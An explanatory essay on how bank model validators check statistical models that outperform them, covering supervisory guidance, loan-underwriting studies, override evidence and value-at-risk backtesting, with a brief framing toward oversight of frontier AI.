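# How bank model validators review models that outperform them, and what carries over to frontier AI

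## What model validators do, and how they can check a better predictor

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate how much a trading desk could lose in a day, and work out how much capital to hold against losses. Model validators are people who check these models but did not build them. Many of the models predict better than anyone in the bank, so a validator usually cannot check an estimate by producing a better one. Validators have other ways to judge whether a model can be trusted, and US bank supervisors have published guidance on these methods since at least 2000. People who oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar difficulty, so the banks' methods are of interest to them too.

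### Models, model risk and the people involved

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), provides the standard definitions. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies, and the OCC supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. For instance, a credit model uses a borrower's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.

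Developers build the model. A business unit, such as the mortgage division, uses it and answers for its performance. Validators, who may be employees or contractors, check the model. Internal auditors check that the validators did their job, but don't repeat the work. A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to validate its own use of the product.

Model risk is the harm that can follow from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A model can contain an error in its data, mathematics or code. A sound model can also do harm if someone applies it where it does not belong, as when a lender uses a model fitted to salaried borrowers on the self-employed. Predictive accuracy in the original setting does not protect against harm from misuse. The model's users are not a reliable check either. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users seldom challenge an output that works to their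 advantage, and that they may think model risk is low simply because results have been good.

### The validator's tools

The central idea in the guidance is *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. For example, a validator might notice that a mortgage model ignores second loans on the same house. However good the validator's analysis is, the challenge is effective only if the mortgage division has to correct the model before launch.

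*Independent validation* means that the people who check a model neither built it nor gain from its approval. A bank might give its credit-card model to reviewers who work outside the card division and whose bonuses do not depend on card lending. The agencies allowed developers to run some of the tests, as long as an independent party critically reviewed that work and added its own tests.

In a review of *conceptual soundness*, a validator checks whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The validator might ask, for example, whether a model fitted to loans from years of rising house prices would work in a falling market. Much of this work is routine. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) start by checking the data for problems such as missing incomes, credit scores outside the possible range and dates in inconsistent formats. They also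 favor inputs whose effect runs in one direction, so that a higher income, for example, generally improves a score. The review also includes sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and treats a large jump in the output as a sign that the model is unstable.

In *benchmarking*, the validator compares the model's outputs with those of another model or source, for example the bank's default estimates with a credit bureau's scores for the same borrowers. Sometimes the bank builds the second model itself, as a challenger model that might replace the one in use. A gap between the two is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the model wrong, since the benchmark is also a prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because two models can share a mistake, and the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned banks against taking "a false degree of comfort" from a close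 match.

*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's predictions with what then happened. Its most common form is backtesting, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. For example, the validator compares the one-year default estimates made last January with the number of defaults by this January.

*Ongoing monitoring* continues these checks after the model goes into use. A lender might check every month whether new applicants still resemble the borrowers in the development data. Monitoring also covers overrides, when people replace or adjust the model's output. The agencies asked banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how they turn out. If loan officers consistently improve on the model by overruling it, the model probably needs rebuilding, but a bank can also find from these records that the officers make things worse.

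### From the 2000 bulletin to the 2026 guidance

Most of these methods were already in the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin to national banks. It set out three procedures: independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events. The OCC was concerned about errors that suited the people making them as well as honest mistakes. For example, a modest change in an assumption about future interest-rate volatility could lower a model's estimate of the bank's exposure, hiding a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit from senior managers who would never notice the change. The OCC wanted every change to be documented and independently reviewed.

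The 2011 guidance replaced that bulletin and widened the subject from validation to the whole life of a model. In it, the Federal Reserve and OCC said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when validators are more independent of the development team and their pay rewards critical review. Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the line of business. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior management. As a practical sign of influence, the agencies proposed a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. They also expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

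On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the 2011 text in 2017, replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The revision keeps the core of the earlier guidance. Effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change, and validation still consists of a review of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. The agencies excluded generative AI from the revision's scope.

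The agencies loosened mainly the requirements surrounding the tools. They now expect the guidance to matter chiefly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models. They narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two texts and notes that the revision drops the annual review, along with most of the discussion of independence and the specific duties of boards.

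Under the new text, non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 guidance was never formally binding either, but its repeated references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it.

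Two further changes are smaller than they first appear. The Federal Reserve and its partners now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on organizational structure. Under the 2011 guidance, supervisors and banks were already expected to judge independence by actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines as a support. The 2026 guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, provided that it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and applies controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance allowed early use where data were too scarce for full testing, as well as temporary exceptions, but it mentioned deadlines for finishing the work, and the 2026 guidance has none.

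Validators can use the same analytical methods as before to review a model that predicts better than anyone at the bank. But they now have weaker outside support for insisting on those methods. That support came from the fixed schedule, the detailed text on independence, and the prospect that an examiner would object. The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden. A bank with a strong validation team may lose little, but the old text probably mattered more at banks where the team was already weak.

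### What it means for a model to outperform its reviewers

In this setting, a model outperforms an expert when both are given information about the same cases and the model's predictions come closer to the eventual outcomes. The model may be very simple, and it need not have any wider understanding of borrowers or markets.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared expert judgment with statistical rules. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the rule equaled or beat the expert in every study, counting as a tie one that Meehl had first scored for the experts. One of the early studies, by Theodore Sarbin in 1943, compared college counselors with an equation that had two inputs, an aptitude test score and the high school record.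 The counselors had both, plus more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and a personal interview. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

The later evidence is much larger and points the same way, though it includes more ties than retellings usually suggest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the statistical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl give one full count, in which 64 of 136 studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the expert. A study counted as favoring one method only if the margin was comparable to being right 60% of the time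 against 50%.

In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula, which gave them an advantage. More training and experience made little difference to the result, which is a problem for any plan to oversee a model by hiring more experienced people to second-guess it case by case. The studies range from medical diagnosis to parole, and the one closest to a bank's own problem is perhaps predicting which firms will go bankrupt. They therefore establish a general tendency, which may not hold for a particular lender.

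### Why scoring takes less skill than forecasting

A developer must discover which facts about a borrower matter and how to combine them to forecast defaults. A validator can score the forecasts without repeating that work, but needs an unaltered record of the predictions, a record of who defaulted, and some elementary statistics.

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default within the year, and the loans default independently of one another. The expected number of defaults is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196, so the standard deviation is √196 = 14. If the model is right, about 95 years in 100 should end with between 172 and 228 defaults. If the year ends with 260 defaults, the count is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. A count that high would occur roughly once in 40,000 years if the model were correct. The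 validator can therefore reject the 2% estimate without assessing individual borrowers or being able to predict which ones would default.

The test is better at discrediting a model than at confirming one. For example, a count of 205 defaults is consistent with both a true default rate of 2% and one of 2.1%.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that borrowers default independently. In a recession they default together, and even a slight correlation makes the number of defaults much more variable. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is ρ, the variance is 196 × (1 + 9,999ρ). A correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 46, which puts 260 defaults only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, too few to reject it. Ten thousand loans in one bad year therefore provide much less information than ten thousand independent loans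 would, so the validator must either know something about how defaults are correlated or wait for several years of results.

The count of defaults tests *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. *Ranking accuracy* is how well the model orders borrowers from safe to risky, whatever the level of its estimates. A model that gives every borrower the same 2% can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among applicants. Halving all of an excellent model's estimates leaves its ranking unchanged, but the bank will then expect only half the defaults that occur. A lender that approves the safest 60% of applicants needs accurate ranking, while one that sets interest rates or reserves from the estimates also needs calibration.

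Even calibration can look right overall when it is wrong within groups of loans. Suppose the model predicts a 1% default rate for half of the 10,000 loans and 3% for the other half, which means 50 defaults and 150. If each half then has 100 defaults, the total matches the forecast of 200, but both halves fail the test badly. This is one reason the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to use a range of tests.

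Validators still need technical skill. Greg Kirczenow, a senior director of AI model risk management at the Royal Bank of Canada, told RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research institute, that validators must be at the same level as the developers they challenge. He also argued that a bank can test whether a complicated model is robust and fair without being able to explain how it reached a decision. Counting defaults shows that something is wrong, but working out why, and what to change, takes someone who could have built the model. Validators also have to wait a year to score a one-year default estimate. Testing the model on past data that the developers set aside shows only, as Kirczenow put it, that the model works on similar data. Until outcomes arrive, a bank depends on conceptual review, benchmarks and early-warning measures, which require more judgment than scoring the model against outcomes.

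### A public record made mostly of failures

It is hard to know from outside how often validators succeed. A costly model failure can lead to an investigation and sometimes a published report, but when a validator stops a model, the result is an internal memo and a delayed launch, which the bank has little reason to publicize. In 2000 the OCC described some of what goes unreported, though it named no bank and gave no counts. It wrote that its staff had seen several cases of serious harm from models and "many more" in which banks escaped large losses only by luck. It added that banks with good validation procedures often found material errors in models they had bought from vendors. The best-documented cases therefore make validation look less effective than it probably is, and they are more useful for learning how a check fails than for estimating how often one works.

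## Loan approval: statistical models compared with human underwriters

Loan approval is better documented than most uses of models in banking, because several lenders have given researchers their application and repayment records. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether a loan meets the lender's standards, can judge the same applicants as a statistical model, and the lender later learns which borrowers repaid their loans. These comparisons mostly favor the models, as wider research on expert judgment would suggest. But people have improved on a good model in some circumstances, and at one bank they undermined a model without overriding it.

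### Freddie Mac's software and the manual underwriters

Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced underwriting software called Loan Prospector in 1995. Skeptics doubted its accuracy and feared that it would shut out low-income borrowers. Gates, Perry and Zorn published a test of it in 2002, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) gives the main results. The sample was nearly 1,000 mortgages made in 1993 and 1994, which Freddie Mac bought in 1995 as part of an affordable-housing initiative. Underwriters had sorted the loans by hand into "accept" and "caution". The researchers ran the same loans through reconstructed versions of the software and tracked which borrowers fell 90 days behind by mid-2001.

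Combining the groups they report, weighted by size, gives these results:

| Rated by | Share rated "accept" | Delinquency among accepted loans (sample average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual underwriters | 51.5% | 1.04 |
| 1995 software | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| 2000 software | 87.4% | 0.70 |

Loans that the underwriters accepted became delinquent slightly more often than the average loan, so in this sample the underwriters' ratings were almost no help in predicting who would pay. The 1995 software rated about 21% of the loans "accept" when the underwriters rated them "caution". The delinquency rate of these loans was one-fifth of the average, the same as for loans that both accepted. Another 27.5% got the opposite ratings, and their delinquency rate was 1.75 times the average.

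The 2000 version accepted almost twice as many loans as the 1995 version. These loans had more delinquencies, but still fewer than the loans the underwriters chose. Setting the cutoff is a business decision, separate from how well the software ranks borrowers, and Freddie Mac used better ranking largely to approve more people. When Gates and colleagues ran 2002 applications through successive versions of the software, the acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version.

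Gates, Waldron and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the software, and the sample is small. The 1995 version provides a cleaner test than the later one, because by 2000 these loans had several years of repayment history that developers could have used in building the later version. The data are especially useful because every loan was funded, including those marked "caution", so the researchers could see what became of borrowers whom the underwriters or the software would have refused. The sample still excludes applicants turned away at the start, so it would not show whether underwriters were good at spotting hopeless cases.

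### A randomized test in auto lending

A much larger comparison comes from a big US auto lender that installed an automated system in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, half to the system and half to the underwriters (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, *Rise of the Machines*, 2021). About 140,000 of the applications became loans. Because the assignment was random, the system and the underwriters received similar applicants.

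Profit on the machine-approved loans was 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) higher than the 26.4% earned on the human-approved loans. Their default rate was 1.6 points (6.8%) lower, which implies that more than a fifth of the human-approved loans defaulted. These were risky loans, so the result may not carry over to a bank with safer customers. The machine-approved loans also had interest rates 0.44 points higher, which accounts for part of the extra profit.

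Jansen and colleagues found two places where the gap widened. One was just below a loan-to-value ratio of 125%, at which a loan is a quarter larger than the car's value. Above 125%, the lender required an exception and a higher rate for risky borrowers. Lenders compete for loans at the dealership, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to keep a risky borrower's loan just below 125% and offer an attractive price. After three years, machine-approved loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than human-approved ones.

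The other was complicated applications. The later published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human performance fell on riskier and more complex ones while the machine's stayed fairly steady. This contradicts the argument, often made for human underwriters, that they can handle unusual cases.

That steadiness may depend on ordinary economic conditions. Khoei, in a paper scheduled for the American Finance Association's 2026 conference, studied auto loans during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that default rates under automated underwriting worsened substantially relative to those under human underwriting. The deterioration was greatest among higher-risk borrowers, the group where the machine had the biggest advantage in the earlier experiment. This doesn't show that the human underwriters ended up ahead,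 but it does mean that a validator should not treat a model's lead over them as fixed.

*The value of Man in AI and Man*, slides for a 2026 study, reports that a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, relied on human decisions from 2016 to 2020 and on an AI model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, according to Chen, Cheng and colleagues in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, the model has processed every application and a loan officer has made the final decision. These periods are harder to compare than the two halves of the auto lender's applications, because the Chinese economy changed along with the lender's method. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment that also provides evidence against trusting AI completely with loan decisions.

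### When overrides help and when they hurt

A model that outperforms underwriters working alone may not outperform underwriters who can see its output and correct it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested such corrections in an experiment with 428 trade creditors, suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery. All used a credit-information service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In late 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers an on-screen slider and invited them to adjust the recommended limit up or down based on their own expertise and private information.

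The suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommended limits. They did not lend more in total, so raising one customer's limit generally meant lowering another's. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The gain came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For publicly listed firms, and for private firms with social media accounts, the suppliers' adjustments made no detectable difference.

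Rating agencies, which grade debt by its risk of default, adjusted their models' output with much worse results. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices, and the top slice takes losses last. The larger the slice graded AAA, the top grade, the easier the CDO is to sell. One leading agency's model supported an AAA grade for 63.4% of the average CDO, but the agency gave that grade to 75.5%. It adjusted the share upward in 84% of cases.

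The deals that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments. In the bottom fifth, adjustments raised the average AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the top fifth the adjustment was about zero. The agencies said they considered factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and backup sources of cash. Griffin and Tang found that these explained almost none of the pattern, although they could not exclude some factor missing from their data. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The adjustments did not correct the model's errors and probably added to them. This doesn't show that the model was right, and Griffin and Tang did not test its assumptions about how closely the underlying loans would default together.

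The suppliers often had information the model lacked, such as how a customer had behaved in earlier dealings, and they helped only where the model was short of data. They also lost money if a customer failed to pay. The rating agencies, by contrast, earned fees from the firms whose deals they rated, and those firms could take their business elsewhere. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which is hard to explain by better knowledge of the loans.

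Pay has a similar effect inside banks. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) studied an experiment in which a large bank moved some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Originations rose by 31% and the likelihood of default by 28%. According to the 2019 paper, even the suppliers with the slider had worse payment outcomes with customers that several lenders were competing for, while their sales orders grew. They may have accepted some late payment in exchange for sales. This finding is less certain than the one about obscure firms, because the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets and does not mention worse payment there.

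Incentives and information probably both matter, and two studies of such different businesses cannot separate their effects. A validator can apply this when reading the bank's record of overrides. If nearly all the overrides go in the direction that earns someone a fee, and the written reasons do not predict which cases are overridden, the validator has grounds to object before any loans default. One-sided overrides do not prove bad judgment, because a model can be too cautious, so the validator still needs the later outcomes to settle the question.

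### Re-entering the inputs until the loan passes

A bank could respond to such evidence by forbidding overrides. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines how loan officers behaved at a large European bank that relied on its model alone for consumer loans. The officer entered the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cutoff. The officer could not overrule a rejection, but could change the details and ask for a new rating. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of salary, based on loan volume and terms but not on defaults.

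Between May 2008 and June 2010, the officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications. In one case from May 2009, an officer entered a €4,000 loan for an applicant with €23,000 of existing debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

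Officers sometimes re-enter data to correct typing errors. At most ratings, loans with many attempts defaulted about as often as others with the same final rating, as would be expected if officers were only correcting errors. At the cutoff, they defaulted more often. In 2008, when the cutoff was 14, loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year 12.15% of the time if the officer had made more than two attempts, and 7.09% otherwise. The bank tightened the cutoff to 11 in January 2009 without lowering the officers' sales targets, and the extra attempts moved to the new cutoff. Loans there defaulted 10.11% of the time after more than two attempts, and 7.83% otherwise. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating helped predict default, but the improvement from the first rating to the last did not.

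A validator comparing predictions with outcomes at this bank would have found more defaults than predicted just inside the cutoff and might reasonably have blamed the model. Recalibrating it would then have penalized honest applicants with the same rating. The bank's official systems kept only the final attempt. The evidence needed for the correct diagnosis was in a single risk-management system, which had archived every attempt but which the bank had rarely used. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

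### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

All these comparisons have the same gap in their evidence, because a lender can see whether the borrowers it approved defaulted but not whether those it rejected would have repaid. Costello and colleagues note that most lending data do not reveal the good loans that lenders turned down. Developers usually fit the next version of a model to approved borrowers, so if the current one rejects too many people with, say, short credit histories, they may never get the data needed to correct it.

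Overrides create a similar gap in the repayment data. If an officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, there is no repayment record. If an officer approves someone the model would have refused, there is a record, but the officer may have had good reasons for choosing that applicant that don't apply to others the model would refuse. Even the auto lender's experiment doesn't supply the missing data, because it randomized who made the decision, not whether the applicant got a loan.

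The direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants a lender would normally reject. Suppose a model puts the chance of default at 15% for each of 2,000 such applicants. The lender draws 500 of them by lottery, lends to them and waits a year. If the model is right and defaults are independent, the expected number of defaults is 500 × 0.15 = 75, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 8. Only 40 borrowers default, which is more than four standard deviations below the forecast, so the model has overstated the risk of this group. The observed default rate is 8%, and allowing for sampling error, the rate for the whole group is probably between about 5.6% and 10.4%.

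That conclusion depends on the lottery. If loan officers had chosen the 500, a low default count might only mean that they had picked the safest of the rejected applicants, and the other 1,500 could still be as risky as the model predicted.

Correlated defaults weaken this test too. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two borrowers, the result is only 1.8 standard deviations below the forecast. To avoid mistaking a good year for a faulty model, the lender can check its ordinary borrowers over the same period. If their defaults were also about half the forecast, a good economy is the likelier explanation, though the model could instead be too pessimistic about everyone.

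Such a test loses money if the model is right. If each loan is for $10,000, a repaid loan earns $800 and a default loses $6,000, the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 11.8%. The 500 loans would lose $110,000 at the predicted 15% but earn $128,000 at the observed 8%, and lending to the other 1,500 applicants on the same terms would have earned about $384,000 more. The lender does not know the outcome beforehand, and borrowers who default are also harmed, through damaged credit records. A smaller test risks less money but may be inconclusive, because with 100 loans the same 8% default rate would be only about two standard deviations below the forecast. A lender can reduce the expected loss by drawing more applicants from just beyond the cutoff and fewer from the riskiest group, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results to match.

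Lenders that will not pay for a lottery have to use weaker substitutes. The usual one, reject inference, uses the repayment records of approved applicants who look similar on paper to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. It fails when the lender rejected people for reasons that are not in the data. If a loan officer turned down applicants for giving evasive answers, comparing them with approved applicants who have the same income and credit score will make them look safer than they are. A lender can also ask a credit bureau how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but this covers only those who got credit elsewhere, often on different terms.

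Past policy changes can provide better evidence. The European bank had lent to applicants rated 12 to 14 until the end of 2008, so it already had repayment records for the kind of people it began rejecting in January 2009. But those records come from a different year, and officers had distorted the ratings nearest the old cutoff by re-entering inputs. A bank that assigns applications to officers more or less at random can also compare strict officers with lenient ones, since the additional people the lenient officers approve are roughly those the strict ones would have refused. This works only for borderline applicants, because there are no repayment records for people every officer rejects.

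## Trading-loss forecasts: testing against daily results

Each evening, a bank's risk model forecasts how much its trading positions could lose by the next close, and a day later the bank knows what they made or lost. A lender waits a year or more to learn whether a loan was sound, and it learns little about the applicants it refused. Few other banking models suit outcomes analysis as well as trading-loss forecasts do, so they are a good case for seeing how much a validator can learn from results alone.

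The forecast is *value at risk* (VaR), a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Such a day is called an *exception*. VaR does not estimate how much more than $10 million the bank will lose on an exception.

Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. The bank works out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. The fifth-worst result marks off the worst 1% of days, so the bank uses it as the VaR. The method assumes that tomorrow will resemble some day in that period.

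### The Basel Committee's test

Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own VaR models to set part of their capital requirement. A bank that reports a lower VaR has to hold less capital, so regulators needed a way to check the models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, provided one in *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996).

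The bank compares each day's profit or loss with the VaR it calculated the evening before, and counts the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct 99% model averages 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions over that period. The count places the model in a green, yellow or red zone and determines the number by which the bank multiplies VaR to get its capital requirement. The bank repeats the count every quarter.

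| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that a correct model has this many or more | Chance that a model with twice the permitted rate has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% |
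| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% |

The committee chose penalties to roughly offset the error. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the bank's VaR covers only 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss that covers 99% of days is about 1.14 times the loss that covers 98%, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4. Extreme losses are more common in real trading than in a normal distribution, so the correction may need to be larger.

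In the yellow zone, the burden is on the bank to show that its model is sound. The bank documents and explains each exception. The most serious explanations are plain errors, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly. The model may also treat some instruments too crudely, or markets may have moved more than nearly any model would have predicted. In that last case, the Basel Committee did not want to punish the bank for bad luck. In the red zone, it wanted the increase to be automatic except in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

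Even with daily results, someone must decide which profit figure to test VaR against. VaR assumes that the bank holds the same positions until the next close, but the bank's reported profit also includes fees and the gains or losses on trades made during the day. Suppose a desk with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees. The reported loss is $9 million, so the test records no exception. The committee urged banks to test against both the actual result and a hypothetical one for unchanged positions. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks in their US and international sample still used profits that included fees and trades made during the day. In their simulations, using such profits could lead a validator to accept a faulty model.

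### What a year of results can detect

The last two columns of the table come from the binomial distribution. If each day has the same chance *p* of an exception, independently of other days, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01, and the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. For a model with twice the permitted rate, *p* is 0.02 and the same sum is 43.9%. Nearly half the time, the supervisor would see nothing wrong with it.

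If supervisors waited for seven exceptions, they would wrongly suspect only 1.4% of correct models but would miss 76.4% of those that produce exceptions at double the permitted rate. Because moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, the committee chose three zones with graded penalties instead of a single pass mark.

More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would flag about 8% of correct models and miss only about 10% of those with the doubled rate. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank will have changed its positions and probably its model.

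The test can miss errors large enough to matter. If results are normally distributed, a model that produces exceptions at three times the permitted rate understates VaR by about a fifth, but still has a 12.8% chance of a green result.

### Exceptions that come together

The binomial calculation assumes that an exception today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. Five exceptions scattered over a year and five in one week produce the same Basel count, but in the second case the bank's VaR was too low throughout a week of heavy losses. Statisticians therefore test the number of exceptions and their timing separately.

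Paul Kupiec's 1995 test concerns the total. For *x* exceptions in *n* days, it compares the probability of the record under a 1% exception rate with its probability under the observed rate, *x*/*n*:

LR = −2 ln [ 0.99^(*n*−*x*) × 0.01^*x* / ((1 − *x*/*n*)^(*n*−*x*) × (*x*/*n*)^*x*) ].

A value above 3.84 rejects the 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Five exceptions in 250 days give 1.96, too low to reject the model, while seven give 5.50. Unlike the Basel count, the test can also reject a model for having too few exceptions.

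Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks the timing of exceptions. It estimates one exception rate for days that follow an exception and another for all other days, then measures how much better the two rates fit the record than a single rate does. A model again fails if the statistic exceeds 3.84. If none of the five exceptions falls on the day after another, the statistic is about 0.2. If they fall on five consecutive days, it is about 31. A model can therefore pass the test on the total number of exceptions and still fail this one badly. Because Christoffersen's test compares only neighboring days, it can miss a bad month in which exceptions come every few days. He and Denis Pelletier addressed this in 2004 by testing the number of days between exceptions.

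### A simple equation against six banks' models

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) applied these tests to the models of six large US banks, using daily records from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' models covered tens of thousands of positions and several thousand interest rates, exchange rates and prices. The paper also built a rival model for each bank, using only that bank's past profits and losses.

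The rival was a GARCH model, a standard way to forecast how widely a series will swing. It estimates tomorrow's variance as

*a* + *b* × (today's surprise)² + *c* × (today's variance),

where the surprise is the gap between the day's result and its forecast, and *a*, *b* and *c* come from past data. A large surprise raises the forecast immediately, and the effect fades over the following days. The VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations below the forecast profit.

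Correct models would have averaged about 36 exceptions across the six banks' 3,640 daily forecasts. The banks' models had 16, so their VaRs were generally too high. But 14 of the 16 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. Some of the losses far exceeded the VaR.

The GARCH model had 43 exceptions, much closer to the target, although its VaR was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks and less than 40% of it at three of them. It also responded faster to the 1998 turmoil, when its VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while those five banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. During the three months of turmoil, the GARCH model had more exceptions than the banks' models, 20 against 14, but its total and largest losses beyond VaR over the whole sample were comparable,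 and it would have required less capital.

The evidence for the simple model was mixed. The formal tests rejected about as many GARCH models as bank models, and some GARCH exceptions still clustered. The GARCH model also had an advantage because it was fitted to reported profits, which included fees that the banks' VaRs left out. Still, the banks had far more information and did not forecast better by these measures.

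A validator who could not have built any of the six models could therefore have found their two main faults: the VaRs were too high in ordinary times and rose too slowly in bad ones.

The comparison worked because the results came daily, soon after each forecast, and were numbers that needed little interpretation. Each bank supplied more than 500 results in a little over two years, enough to estimate the equation and update it daily as markets changed. At one result a year, collecting that many would take more than 500 years. Default estimates for large companies have a similar shortage of outcomes to test against.

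However, the equation cannot replace the bank's model, because it cannot identify which positions create the risk or estimate what would happen if a desk doubled its holdings of Italian bonds.

### Too high in calm years, too low in the crisis

The Canadian evidence on overstated VaR is more extreme. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) extracted daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest banks. The data contained two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, while correct models would have produced 74 on average. Pérignon and colleagues estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

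Banks overstate VaR partly because many calculate it for each business and add up the results, as if every business would have its worst day at the same time. VaR also looks high next to reported profits because it leaves out fee income. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each US bank's average profit as a rough correction, the overall exception rate rose to about 1%, but it barely changed at the three most cautious banks. Those banks had less modeling experience, and their managers may have added a margin because they did not trust the models.

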